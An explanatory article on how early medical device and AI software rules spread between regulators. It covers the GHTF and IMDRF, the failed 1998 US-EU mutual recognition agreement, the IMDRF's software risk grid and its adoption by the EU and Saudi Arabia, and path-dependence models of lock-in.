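# How one regulator's early AI rules spread to other jurisdictions

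## How one regulator's rules reach another

Policy diffusion is the spread of a law or rule from one government to others. It is important for new kinds of product because a regulator that acts early has to decide, without precedent, what the product is, which later changes to it need a new review, and what documents its maker must submit. Governments that regulate later often borrow from the early regulator's text. For adaptive software, meaning software whose behavior changes after approval, medical device regulation has the longest record of such borrowing. Since 2019, lawmakers writing general rules for artificial intelligence have also borrowed from one another, including in their rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

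Suppose a company makes a program that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It sells the program in ten countries and retrains it every three months on images from more hospitals. Each retraining slightly changes which X-rays the program flags, so each country has to decide whether the retrained version is a new product. If all ten decide it is, the company files forty applications a year, and doctors in any country where review takes longer than three months never have the current version. If only five do, patients in different countries soon get readings from different versions of the program.

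A maker can avoid the problem by not changing the program. Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the American market at the end of 2024 were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had proposed a remedy in 2019, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA approves the plan along with the product, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application.

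### What there is to copy

The definition of a medical device determines whether the maker has to deal with the regulator at all. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that writes non-binding common documents, has a shared definition. According to its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a device is any article, including software, that its manufacturer intends for one of a list of medical purposes, such as diagnosis or treatment, and that does not work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. The X-ray program meets this definition, but a program that books the X-ray appointments presumably does not, even if the same company wrote both. Even with shared wording, some countries count disinfectants or aids for people with disabilities as devices and others do not.

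A change category is a class of product change that determines whether the maker must seek new approval, notify the regulator or do neither. Differences between countries' categories cause problems for the maker of the X-ray program, because the same retraining can require a new approval in one country and a short notice in another. A PCCP in effect adds another category, for changes that the regulator has accepted in advance.

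A documentation format is the prescribed structure of the file that a maker submits. When two regulators share a format, the maker can reuse more of its work from one country in the other, without rewriting the same test reports under different headings. Regulators can agree on a format more easily than on a change category, because they can share a format and still disagree about whether the evidence in the file is good enough.

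### The routes

The most formal route is harmonization, in which regulators agree on common texts that each then applies under its own law. IMDRF distinguishes it from convergence, a looser and gradual process in which countries' requirements grow more alike, for instance because they all use the same technical standards. In one example of harmonization, IMDRF's latest text on adaptive software, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), took up an idea that one of its members, the FDA, had already tried at home. A 2022 law had given the FDA explicit authority to accept these plans (PCCPs). *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the text as a list of principles for regulators who want to write their own PCCP rules, along with the elements that a maker's plan should contain.

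A few regulators can also publish guidance jointly without waiting for a whole forum to agree. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, did this with five guiding principles for change plans, which AI Standards Hub's *Frameworks and principles* lists. A larger group that takes up the subject later then starts from the smaller group's draft.

Under mutual recognition and reliance, a regulator uses another's assessments without adopting its rules. In mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's assessments as valid. Under an agreement between Australia and the United Kingdom, for example, Britain accepts some certificates that the Australian regulator issues to Australian manufacturers, with no further review, and Australia accepts some certificates from British assessment bodies. In reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but makes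 its own decision and is responsible for it. Singapore, for example, offers a shortened review for devices that one of its reference regulators has already approved, but still makes the final decision.

Reliance can save a lot of time. *The Reliance Playbook* (Wong, 2026), a presentation by an official of Singapore's regulator, cites a manufacturer that reported cutting its global approval timeline from 18 months to 8 during Covid-19. This is one company's figure from a pandemic, cited by an agency that runs a reliance program, so it is weak evidence of how much time reliance usually saves.

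Neither arrangement requires the two rulebooks to match, but mismatches make both harder to use. IMDRF gives an example in which one regulator sorts devices into four risk tiers and another into three. The first maps its tiers onto the other's, finds that the other exempts low-risk devices from registration, and leaves those devices out of its reliance program. Mismatches over adaptive software are harder to resolve. Brazil's shortened review requires the device to be essentially identical to the one approved abroad. A program that its maker has retrained twice under an American change plan may no longer meet that test, and Brazil would then have to either review it afresh or accept something like the American plan. So a regulator that starts by relying on another's decisions can come under pressure to adopt its rules for software changes as well.

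Legislatures sometimes copy rules from other jurisdictions, and companies sometimes apply a rule in places where no government requires it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford's term "Brussels effect" describes both ways that European Union rules spread. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which EU rules change the products that companies offer elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which EU rules influence other countries' laws. The EU's 2016 data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects.

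The *de facto* effect depends on whether a company that has built an EU-compliant version finds it more profitable to sell that version everywhere or to maintain a second, non-compliant one. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to sell a single version where the EU market is too big to abandon, EU rules are stricter than others on at least some point, regulators are competent enough to make compliance workable, and buyers will not reject a somewhat more expensive product. A single version is also more likely when a second would be expensive, as it is if the company would have to split development early and run two sets of systems side by side. They thought a single version particularly likely for medical devices and less likely for credit-scoring systems, because credit-scoring markets are more regional.

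They also gave several reasons a legislature might copy the text itself. Lawmakers may expect EU rules to be good and to suit their own aims. The EU may promote its text in international negotiations or attach it to trade terms. And if local companies already follow EU rules in order to sell in Europe, a similar law at home costs them little extra. On these grounds, they forecast both kinds of effect for parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then only a proposal. AI laws passed since then have tested that forecast.

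### Why a government copies

Two governments can end up with the same rule for different reasons. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four. In learning, officials see how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded. In competition, they respond to economic effects that cross the border. A city may hold back from banning smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town, while a common standard for infrastructure becomes more attractive as neighbors adopt it. In imitation, they copy a government they want to resemble. In coercion, they face outside pressure through trade terms, conditions on money or a higher government's law. Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference between learning and imitation with a child who sees someone burn a hand on a stove and stays away from it, and a child who jumps off the garage roof because an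 older brother did.

They tested the four mechanisms (learning, imitation, competition and coercion) on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The laws covered smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes. For learning, they measured the share of a state's population already living under a local law of the same type. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city had adopted one. For competition, they divided the population of nearby cities without the law by the city's own population. If neither had the law, a town whose only neighbor was a city five times its size scored 5, and the city scored 0.2. For coercion, they looked at state laws, especially those that barred cities from passing their own.

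The data showed evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded quickly, which is consistent with the idea that a government copying another simply to resemble it has no reason to wait for results. Larger cities were better at learning from others, less afraid of economic losses to their neighbors, and less likely to imitate.

Cities in one federation are an imperfect stand-in for national regulators, and Shipan and Volden say that the categories overlap more in practice than in theory. The mechanisms do apply to countries, though, and Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, had used nearly the same four to explain how liberal economic and political policies spread internationally. The lack of evidence that a new rule works is a harder problem. Antismoking laws turned out well and cities rarely repealed them, so a city that waited could learn from the results.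 A regulator deciding whether to copy a new rule for adaptive software has much less evidence, because the rule's effects show only after makers have updated many products under it. Very early copying in this field is therefore more likely to be imitation, or a response to trade, than learning.

The political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe disputed the idea that the biggest economy's rule becomes the common one. Their *Setting International Standards* (2003) asked whether technical merit or power decides which product standards become international. Countries setting a common standard face a coordination problem, since each would like its own standard to win but all of them lose if none does. Their later book, *The New Global Rulers*, traced a country's influence to the ability of its standard-setters to supply information in time and to speak with a single voice. In The Regulatory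 Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they wrote that influence depends on how well the domestic standards organizations "complement" the international one, rather than on economic power.

Timing matters because the two main global bodies for product standards, ISO and IEC, reward early involvement, as Büthe and Mattli found in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*. Europe's national standards bodies are used to agreeing on a position among themselves. The United States has many separate organizations with no clear hierarchy, which puts it at a disadvantage despite the size of its market.

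Mattli and Büthe described an American disadvantage in private standards bodies. It largely disappears in IMDRF, a forum of regulators, because the FDA alone speaks for the United States on devices and often arrives with a draft it has already tried. The FDA can also set the agenda. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF publishes regulatory reliance playbook, document on selecting adverse event terminologies*, dates the proposal for the reliance playbook to a meeting in Washington in 2024, a year when the FDA chaired the forum.

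### Why an early rule stays

A rule that has spread can be hard to replace, even when people know of a better one. This is called lock-in, and it happens when changing the rule is more burdensome than keeping it. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, and *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) examines why it still begins with those six letters. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars from clashing, and Remington took over production in 1873. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon had designs with no typebars to clash, and some had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry was nevertheless settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

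David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its inventors had adapted to Remington's layout from the start. Typists and typewriters were useful to each other only if they shared a layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new QWERTY machine made the layout more worth learning. Typewriter makers could change their keyboards cheaply, while trained typists found it hard to change their habits, so the makers adapted to the typists.

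Device manufacturers build files, procedures and staff training around an existing rule. A regulator writing its first rule on adaptive software has made no such investment, so it will tend to adapt to the rule manufacturers already follow, much as typewriter makers adopted the keyboard layout typists already knew.

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this kind of story into a model, first in Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in a much-cited article of 1989. Two technologies compete, adopters arrive one by one in random order, and each weighs a natural preference against the advantage of joining the larger crowd. The same reasoning works for regulators. Suppose there are two rules for retrained software, X and Y. Half the world's regulators prefer X on its merits and half prefer Y, by an amount *d* in either case. Suppose also that a regulator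 gains *r* for each regulator by which one rule leads the other, since makers can reuse their files and colleagues abroad can share assessments. A regulator that prefers Y will copy X once

*r* × (lead of X) > *d*.

With *r* = 1 and *d* = 3, a lead of three produces a tie and the regulator keeps its own rule. At a lead of four it copies. From then on every newcomer picks X whatever it prefers, and the lead can only grow. Until that point the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails, and the chances follow from the theory of random walks:

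| Lead of X | What a regulator that prefers Y does | Chance that X ends up locked in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps Y | 50% |
| 1 | keeps Y | 62.5% |
| 2 | keeps Y | 75% |
| 3 | keeps Y | 87.5% |
| 4 | copies X | 100% |

If neither rule starts ahead, an average of sixteen regulators choose before one rule leads by four. If the gain from sharing a rule with other regulators doubles to *r* = 2, a lead of two is enough to settle the contest, and the average falls to four regulators. Close trade ties therefore shorten the contest.

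The same arithmetic shows why revision is hard. Say twenty regulators use X when someone devises a better rule, Z. A regulator that adopts Z alone gives up an advantage of 20, so Z has to be better by more than 20 before any of them switches. If they all switched together, a much smaller improvement would be enough.

The winning rule need not be the better one in the long run. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example in which one technique is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while another starts at 4 and gains 3. Every adopter chooses the first technique. By the ninetieth adoption it is worth 19, but the other would have been worth 31 after the same number of adoptions. Similarly, a rule that is easy to apply today can beat one that would have improved more with use.

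Arthur simplified his model so that he could solve it. His adopters cannot wait, do not try to guess what others will do, and choose only once, whereas regulators amend their rules. Nobody owns or promotes either technology in the model, while the FDA and the European Commission plainly promote their texts. The model counts every adopter equally, although a device maker cares far more about the American market than about a small one. A regulator can also copy part of a rule, such as the definition, and keep its own change categories. Arthur noted that if the gains from others adopting the same technology level off, the two technologies may share the market indefinitely. That seems quite likely for device rules, since a maker whose file already serves a handful of large markets gains little when one more small country accepts it.

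The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose criticism Puffert summarizes, objected to the conclusion about bad outcomes. If people can foresee that one option will be better and can coordinate, they have every reason to steer toward it, so an inferior result should survive only where the burden of fixing it outweighs the benefit. They also attacked the keyboard example, arguing that the tests showing a large advantage for the rival Dvorak layout were dubious and citing ergonomic studies that put the advantage at two to six percent at most. They never addressed David's point about typing instruction, so QWERTY remains a fair illustration of how a slender lead can decide a contest, but it is weak evidence that the losing layout was much better.

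Defenders of the idea answer that foresight is usually poor when it would matter, and that lock-in can happen before anyone knows how good the alternatives are. Both sides are partly right about regulators. A regulator choosing change categories in 2019 could hardly have foreseen the medical software of 2026. But regulators, unlike Arthur's adopters, can meet and agree to change together, and for medical devices they began doing so in 1992.

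## 1992 to 2012: a common file format and an attempt at mutual recognition

In September 1992, senior officials and industry representatives from Europe, the United States, Canada and Japan met in Nice to discuss bringing their medical device rules closer together. They then formed the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a voluntary group of regulators and manufacturers. It first met in Brussels in January 1993, and Australia joined that November as the fifth founding member.

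The founders had mutual recognition in mind from the start. According to The Gray Sheet's *International Quality Systems Guidance Document to Be Developed*, a trade-press report on the Brussels meeting, the group's task was to remove the obstacles to mutual recognition agreements for devices. Differences between the countries' rules were one of them.

It was also a good moment to align the rules. Europe was starting to apply new device directives, and the FDA was about to propose new manufacturing rules. All four governments were taking the ISO 9000 series, a set of international standards for quality management, as their starting point. A subgroup could therefore reconcile the American and European texts before either was final and before manufacturers had built their procedures around them. The Gray Sheet expected product approval to be harder to align because the four approval programs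 differed so much.

### How the task force worked

The GHTF's study groups, eventually five, each wrote guidance on one part of device regulation, such as factory audits or accident reports. Member regulators could adopt the guidance but did not have to. IMDRF's *GHTF Mission Summary* says the guidance was also for countries that were still building a regulatory system and could model it on the founders' practices. A 2002 training seminar in Singapore drew 41 regulators and 59 industry representatives from Latin America and Asia, according to IMDRF's *GHTF History*. Vietnam's 2016 device decree largely follows a Southeast Asian directive that refers to GHTF texts.

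For its first eight years the GHTF had no procedure for approving its own documents. Several drafts were ready in February 1998, but the members decided that they could not distribute them further without one. The FDA, which held the chair, drafted procedures, but at a 1999 meeting in Bethesda the other members found them too prescriptive. According to IMDRF's *GHTF Organisational Structure*, only regulators had sat on the committee behind the draft, although industry had taken part in the GHTF since 1992. After industry members commented on this, the chair set up a new group with one regulator and one industry representative from each founding member. The GHTF accepted that group's rules in September 2000.

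### The Essential Principles

One of the drafts held up in 1998 became the GHTF's most widely adopted text, the Essential Principles of Safety and Performance, a list of results that every medical device should achieve. The 2005 version opens with six general principles. Under the first, a device should not endanger patients or users when used as intended, and any remaining risks should be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. Under the second, the maker should first identify risks, then design them out where possible, reduce what is left with protective measures such as alarms, and finally warn users about the rest. Under the other four, a device should perform as intended, keep doing so for its whole lifetime, survive transport and storage, and have benefits that outweigh its side effects. More specific principles follow, for instance on the toxicity of materials.

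Under the principles, the maker chooses how to achieve each result and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. A country could therefore adopt the principles without changing who approves devices or how strictly, which probably explains much of their spread.

The principles also resembled existing European law. Donawa's *Guidance Documents*, a consultancy's overview, notes their similarity to its Essential Requirements, so European regulators and manufacturers had little to change. In the implementation report that IMDRF (2026) published in September, eleven regulators, including the EU, Japan and China, assess themselves as following the current version in full. Canada, Britain and the United States assess themselves as following it in part. Part of the reason for the American answer may be the 510(k) notification, the FDA's main route to market for medium-risk devices,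 which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale rather than to compare it with a list of principles.

### The summary technical file

In 1995 the GHTF asked one of its study groups to develop a standard format for the file that a maker submits before sale. The result was the Summary Technical Documentation, or STED. A maker's full technical records are often extensive and spread over several sites. The STED is a summary of them, prepared for a reviewer. Under GHTF's *Summary Technical Documentation for Demonstrating Conformity to the Essential Principles* (2008), the final version, it contains:

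- a description of the device, its intended use and patients, its risk class, its novel features, and earlier or similar devices
- the labels, instructions and promotional material
- an outline of the design stages and manufacturing processes, with the sites where they take place
- a checklist of the Essential Principles
- a summary of the risks and how the maker has controlled them
- test results, including software tests and clinical evidence

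The checklist connects the file to the principles. For the X-ray program described earlier, a few of its rows might look like this:

| Essential Principle | Applies? | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device performs as intended | Yes | In-house test on X-rays with known diagnoses | Test report |
| The maker has reduced risks in the set order | Yes | Recognized standard for risk management | Risk management file |
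| Materials are not toxic to the patient | No | The program contains no materials | None |

A reviewer in any country could use these rows to find the test report. The GHTF sorted devices into four classes by risk, from A to D. It expected makers to submit a STED for every device in classes C and D, but to prepare one for a device in class A or B only if a regulator asked.

The STED was a loose format, even though it was meant to be a common one. The 2008 guidance recommends no specific layout, though it says it would help if makers used the same section headings. Not every regulator accepted the STED, either. GHTF's 2002 draft, *Summary Technical Documentation for Demonstrating Conformity to the Essential Principles*, includes a flowchart in which the maker asks each regulator whether it will take a STED alone, a STED with national additions, or only its own national forms. The FDA tested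 whether the draft format was workable in a pilot program covering 510(k) notifications and its more demanding premarket approval applications.

The EU went further and put a similar structure into binding law with its 2017 device regulation, which prescribes the contents of the technical file. *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2022), from Team-NB, the association of Europe's device assessors, uses headings that closely follow the STED's, including the part on previous and similar generations of the device. The IMDRF has since written a more detailed table of contents for submissions.

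The STED suited products that stay the same. It shows a device at one moment, such as the day of the application, and its software section covers the tests the maker ran before "final release". A program that its maker retrains every three months has no final release in that sense. The 2008 guidance has a heading for changes to a device, but under it the GHTF wrote only that a STED could support a request for approval of a change and that guidance would follow. So regulators who later dealt with adaptive software inherited a common file with almost nothing in it about change categories.

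### The 1998 agreement

While the GHTF drafted its texts, trade officials in Washington and Brussels were negotiating mutual recognition directly. According to OECD's *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, preparations began in the late 1980s and the formal talks took four years. The deal covered six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, pharmaceutical manufacturing and medical devices.

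Many of the FDA's enforcement staff disliked the proposed mutual recognition agreement. Dickinson (1997), in *FDA Confronts Mutual Recognition Reality*, reported that they found the wording too loose. By one official estimate, checking Europe's inspections would take up to 50 full-time staff from a field force of 1,100 investigators, at a time of budget cuts. The two sides also argued over publicity, because Americans can request FDA inspection reports under freedom of information law, while Europe kept its own confidential. The president of the European Commission complained to President Clinton that American agencies were being obstructive. Clinica's *FDA summoned over failed mutual recognition agreement (MRA) talks* reported that the White House at one point ordered the FDA to salvage the device talks. The two sides concluded the text in June 1997 and signed it in May 1998.

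In the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), the European Community and the United States each agreed to accept certain reports by the other side's assessors. For all devices, these were reports on the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making products consistently. For listed low- and medium-risk devices, they also included product evaluations. In Europe the assessors were mostly "notified bodies", public or private organizations that governments authorize to check devices.

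Under the agreement, a device still had to meet the rules of the market where it was sold. Suppose a German company wanted to sell a listed medium-risk device in the United States. It would hire a European assessor, who would evaluate the device against American requirements and send a report to the FDA. The FDA would normally endorse the report, but it could ask for clarification or a new evaluation if it found inconsistencies, and it still decided whether to clear the device. The company would need a separate assessment against European rules to sell at home.

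For this reason Lee-Makiyama and Brandt (2016), in *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector*, argued that the arrangement was not really mutual recognition. They contrasted it with the EU's internal market, where a member state must in principle admit any product lawfully on sale in another. In their view, the German company gained only the convenience of applying to an assessor in Europe.

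### The transition that did not end

Before any of this could start, each side had to satisfy itself that the other's assessors were good enough. The device annex took effect in December 1998 and allowed three years for "confidence building", which meant seminars, joint training and inspections that both sides attended. In the last six months, the two sides would decide which assessors were equivalent to their own, and both had to agree on each one.

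FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000) included a draft program that required European assessors to know American device law, the FDA's guidance documents and the standards it recognized. American assessors had to know the European directives well enough to judge a manufacturer that had chosen its own way of meeting them. Joint inspections depended on manufacturers volunteering and hiring an assessor. In June 2000, more than halfway through the three years, the program was still a draft with European edits that the FDA had not accepted. Some of the open points were minor, such as whether the FDA had to give twelve weeks' notice of training in every case.

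When the three-year transition ended in December 2001, neither side was ready to list a single assessor, and they extended it by 24 months. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written jointly with the European Commission and an American standards agency, covers the following year. The FDA confirmed that one British and one German assessor met its criteria. It carried out six audits with European assessors, and the British assessor did two inspections on its own. In November 2002 the FDA was still asking the American assessors about their staff's qualifications. Clinica's *US/EU MRA* described a stalemate at the end of 2004. In February 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the American regulation that put the annex into effect still contained the clause on a three-year transition.

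The OECD study found that only three of the six sectors ever became operational, and that these covered about a fifth of the trade the agreement was meant to help. It attributes this to how each side was organized. In Europe, the Commission handled both trade policy and product rules, so it could make the deal and carry it out. In the United States, independent agencies had to give up some control to serve a trade policy that was not theirs. The failed sectors fit this explanation, since two belonged to the FDA and the third, electrical safety, to the workplace safety agency OSHA. But six sectors are a small sample, and six joint audits in a year could reflect a shortage of money and willing manufacturers as much as reluctance at the FDA.

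### What each route demanded of a regulator

Harmonization took staff time for meetings and a willingness to compromise on wording. After that, a regulator could adopt as much of a text as it liked, at any time. The FDA could try the STED with manufacturers that volunteered while keeping its own forms, and it did not have to judge any other regulator's competence. But a manufacturer with a common file still went through a separate review in each market and could get different decisions.

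Mutual recognition required much more work, and required it sooner. The FDA had to train and observe outside assessors, accept their reports under its own law, and answer to the American public if those assessors missed something. There was no benefit until both sides had listed many assessors. Even then, the benefit would have been modest because makers would still have needed two evaluations. The OECD study noted that such agreements work best in lightly regulated markets, where companies need them least.

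Each side had also promised in the device annex to use the GHTF's results where possible, and the draft program relied on GHTF guidelines for factory audits. Shared texts may make it easier to share assessments, but they were not enough here.

### A forum without industry

In 2011 the GHTF announced that it would close and re-form as a body made up only of regulators. According to MPO's *Members Only* (2011), the aim was to advance harmonization further. That October, regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan and the United States met in Ottawa with the World Health Organization and established the IMDRF. Gaffney's *GHTF Says Final Goodbyes, Shutters Website* (2012) reported that the GHTF disbanded in November 2012 and left its unfinished work to the new forum.

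Critics had called the GHTF a "small, cosy club" of regulators and manufacturers, according to Clinica's *GHTF (Global Harmonization Task Force) begins to realise its potential*. The new forum was larger, with Brazil and China among its founders, but manufacturers, which had helped write the common file, lost their seats and had to influence such texts from outside. In *Global medical imaging, healthcare IT industry looks beyond GHTF*, DITTA, an association of imaging and health software companies, regretted the decision to end the GHTF in its existing form.

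The IMDRF kept the GHTF's basic method. Its documents go through seven stages. The last is implementation, which is at each regulator's discretion and may take a year or more after publication. The IMDRF also took over the GHTF's documents and has since revised the Essential Principles. Regulators returned to sharing factory inspections through a single audit program, but most of the forum's work has been on common texts. Its first text on software, a set of definitions, appeared in 2013.

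## 2013 to 2018: shared definitions and risk categories for medical software

Between 2013 and 2017 an IMDRF working group wrote four documents on medical software, which regulators usually call by their numbers. N10 (2013) defines terms, N12 (2014) sets out risk categories, N23 (2015) covers principles of quality management and N41 (2017) gives advice on clinical evaluation. Device rules at that time dealt mainly with software built into machines and with physical dangers, such as energy passing into the body. But a program on a phone or a hospital server usually does harm by giving wrong information to a doctor or patient who then acts on it.

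The FDA led this work. According to National Law Review (2014), an FDA official headed the group, and the other members were regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, several industry associations and a few companies. Manufacturers had lost their seats in the forum itself but still contributed to its software documents. The FDA official, Bakul Patel, wrote in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014) that the group aimed to create a framework that regulators could build into their own approval routes or classifications. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center, was chairing the forum when it approved N12 that September.

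### The definition in N10

The group defined software as a medical device (SaMD) as software that its maker intends for one or more medical purposes and that achieves them "without being part of a hardware medical device". Software counts as part of a hardware device if the device needs it to achieve the device's medical purpose. The software that drives an infusion pump's motor is therefore not SaMD, while a phone app for diagnosing skin lesions is.

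The X-ray program described earlier is SaMD if a hospital runs it on an ordinary server. If the manufacturer of an X-ray machine builds the same code into the machine, whether the program is SaMD seems to depend on the purpose the manufacturer states for the machine. If that purpose is to take chest X-rays, the machine works without the program, so the program is still SaMD. If the purpose is to take X-rays and flag collapsed lungs, the machine needs the program, so the program is no longer SaMD, although it does the same thing for the same patients.

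N10 also briefly covers changes to software. The group counted any modification during the software's life as a change and sorted maintenance by its purpose. Corrective maintenance fixes known faults, preventive maintenance fixes hidden ones, and perfective maintenance improves the software. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its surroundings change, for example after an operating system update, and does not refer to machine learning. The group did not sort changes by whether the maker has to ask the regulator first, so N10 gave regulators no such categories to copy.

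### The risk grid in N12

The March 2014 draft of N12 offered a framework with "corresponding controls", according to IMDRF's slides, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) Framework for Risk Categorization* (2014). By August the wording had changed to a "possible" framework with "corresponding considerations". In the final text, IMDRF (2014) adds that the categories are not a regulatory classification and that regulators would have to do more work before using them as one. A regulator could approve such a text without promising to change its own law.

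N12 categorizes a program by combining the patient's situation with how people use the program's output. The situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious harm. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or to limit irreversible long-term effects, but there is normally no urgency. It is non-serious if the condition develops slowly and needs only minor treatment. A serious situation counts as critical when lay people use the program without professional help.

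A program treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it helps with treatment or diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease, and so guides the next step. It informs clinical management if it only offers options or gathers information and does not trigger any immediate action. Category IV has the highest impact on patients and category I the lowest:

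| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | II | I | I |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Critical | IV | III | II |

The X-ray program is in category III. A collapsed lung can kill, so the situation is critical, and the program drives clinical management because it sorts patients by urgency, picking out suspicious X-rays for a radiologist to read first. If the maker claimed that the program could diagnose a collapsed lung by itself, it would be in category IV. If the maker also offered it for a minor condition, the whole program would keep the higher category.

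Retraining does not change the category as long as the maker's stated purpose for the program stays the same. The program could be retrained ten times, flagging a different set of patients each time, and remain in category III. The group deliberately left a program's technology, including how transparent its workings are, out of the grid. N12 lists examples of software changes, such as a modified algorithm that affects the diagnosis, but the group added only that some might be significant and others not.

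The sorting is also rough, as some of N12's examples show. Sound therapy for tinnitus is in category III, along with software that plans radiation treatment for tumors. The group rated tinnitus as a serious situation, but described it as a condition for which a "minor therapeutic intervention" is useful, which is nearly its definition of a non-serious one. If tinnitus were rated non-serious, the therapy would be in category II, along with a program that calculates insulin doses.

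### Quality systems and clinical evidence

N23 applies the usual principles of quality management to software makers. As FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* summarizes them, a maker needs accountable leadership with enough resources, support processes that last for the software's whole life, and sound processes for designing, testing, deploying, maintaining and retiring it.

N41 divides the evidence for a program into three parts. The maker of the X-ray program would have to show that doctors accept the link between what the program looks for and a collapsed lung (valid clinical association), that the program processes X-rays correctly (analytical validation), and that its output is useful for the intended patients in practice (clinical validation).

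The FDA planned to adopt N41 as its own guidance. Medtech Insight's *US FDA Plan For Adopting International Software Guideline Draws Industry Concern* called this unusual for the agency and reported that device companies objected because they thought the text did not fit American law and could cause confusion. The FDA issued it anyway, but said that it did not change the agency's current expectations of manufacturers and was not advice for specific cases. The FDA's own officials had steered the text through the forum, and adopting it committed the agency to very little. The FDA made more practical use of N12, whose categories it built into a 2019 proposal on AI software.

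### The EU turns the grid into law

The EU went much further than the FDA by making a version of N12 binding. Its 2017 device regulation sorts devices into four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a paper by COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health software, explains that manufacturers can certify class I devices themselves but need a notified body for the others. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or therapy is in class IIa, unless those decisions may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health (class III), or a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention (class IIb). Monitoring software is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose variation could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class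 I.

MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), a non-binding text from a committee of the EU's member states, explicitly links Rule 11 to N12. The committee explains that the EU introduced the rule partly to mirror the IMDRF's work. An annex in the 2019 version matches category IV to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories II and I to class IIa.

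The EU's copy is stricter than N12 at the bottom of the scale. The EU places every box in the N12 grid in class IIa or higher, so software that the IMDRF rated as low-impact needs an outside assessor in Europe. For example, a program that uses breathing measurements and a symptom diary to anticipate asthma attacks is in category I under N12 but in class IIa under the annex. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes Rule 11 as heavily criticized and says virtually no medical software is in class I.

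Rule 11 also leaves out the columns of the grid, so it does not distinguish software that diagnoses from software that only informs. Read literally, it could put the X-ray program in class III, because a wrong decision about a collapsed lung can be fatal. But the annex puts a program that drives management in a critical situation only in class IIb. The committee also put a program that ranks chemotherapy options in class IIa because it only informs doctors, although a bad choice of chemotherapy can be fatal too. In effect, the committee used a voluntary international grid to read a binding law less strictly than it is written.

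The same grid could also produce different classifications for similar software. In N12, software that analyzes heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in category II. The EU committee put a very similar phone app in category III, and therefore in class IIb, presumably because it considered the situation critical rather than serious.

The EU adopted the international approach to risk but not the N10 definition of which products it covers. The EU's own term, "medical device software", includes programs built into hardware. The committee explains that a program's intended purpose alone should decide how the law treats it, whether it runs in a machine, on a phone or in the cloud.

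### Saudi Arabia adopts all four

Saudi Arabia's device regulator, the SFDA, made the most literal copy of the IMDRF documents. Its *Guidance on Software as a Medical Device*, published in April 2018 after 30 days of public comment, consists of a short foreword followed by the IMDRF's own pages, including the original cover sheets and dates. The foreword lists all four documents and describes their principles as considerations for the regulator, manufacturers and healthcare providers, not as requirements.

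N41 was less than seven months old at the time, so the SFDA could learn almost nothing from other countries' experience with it. In Shipan and Volden's terms, this looks more like imitation than learning, though a regulator with limited staff may have just wanted to avoid writing its own text. Because the principles were not requirements, a bad choice would also have done little harm.

The SFDA did not publish guidance on AI devices until November 2022, and it relied on the texts it had already adopted. Solaiman (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Medical Devices in Saudi Arabia*, calls the result a patchwork of existing international practice. The SFDA noted that there was no agreed international framework for the clinical evaluation of AI devices, and used the three parts of N41 instead. It also referred to N12, the FDA's 2019 proposal and South Korean guidance. The FDA proposal uses the IMDRF's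 categories, and the Korean guidance is meant to align with the IMDRF's principles, so the IMDRF's ideas reached Saudi Arabia both directly and through the American and Korean regulators.

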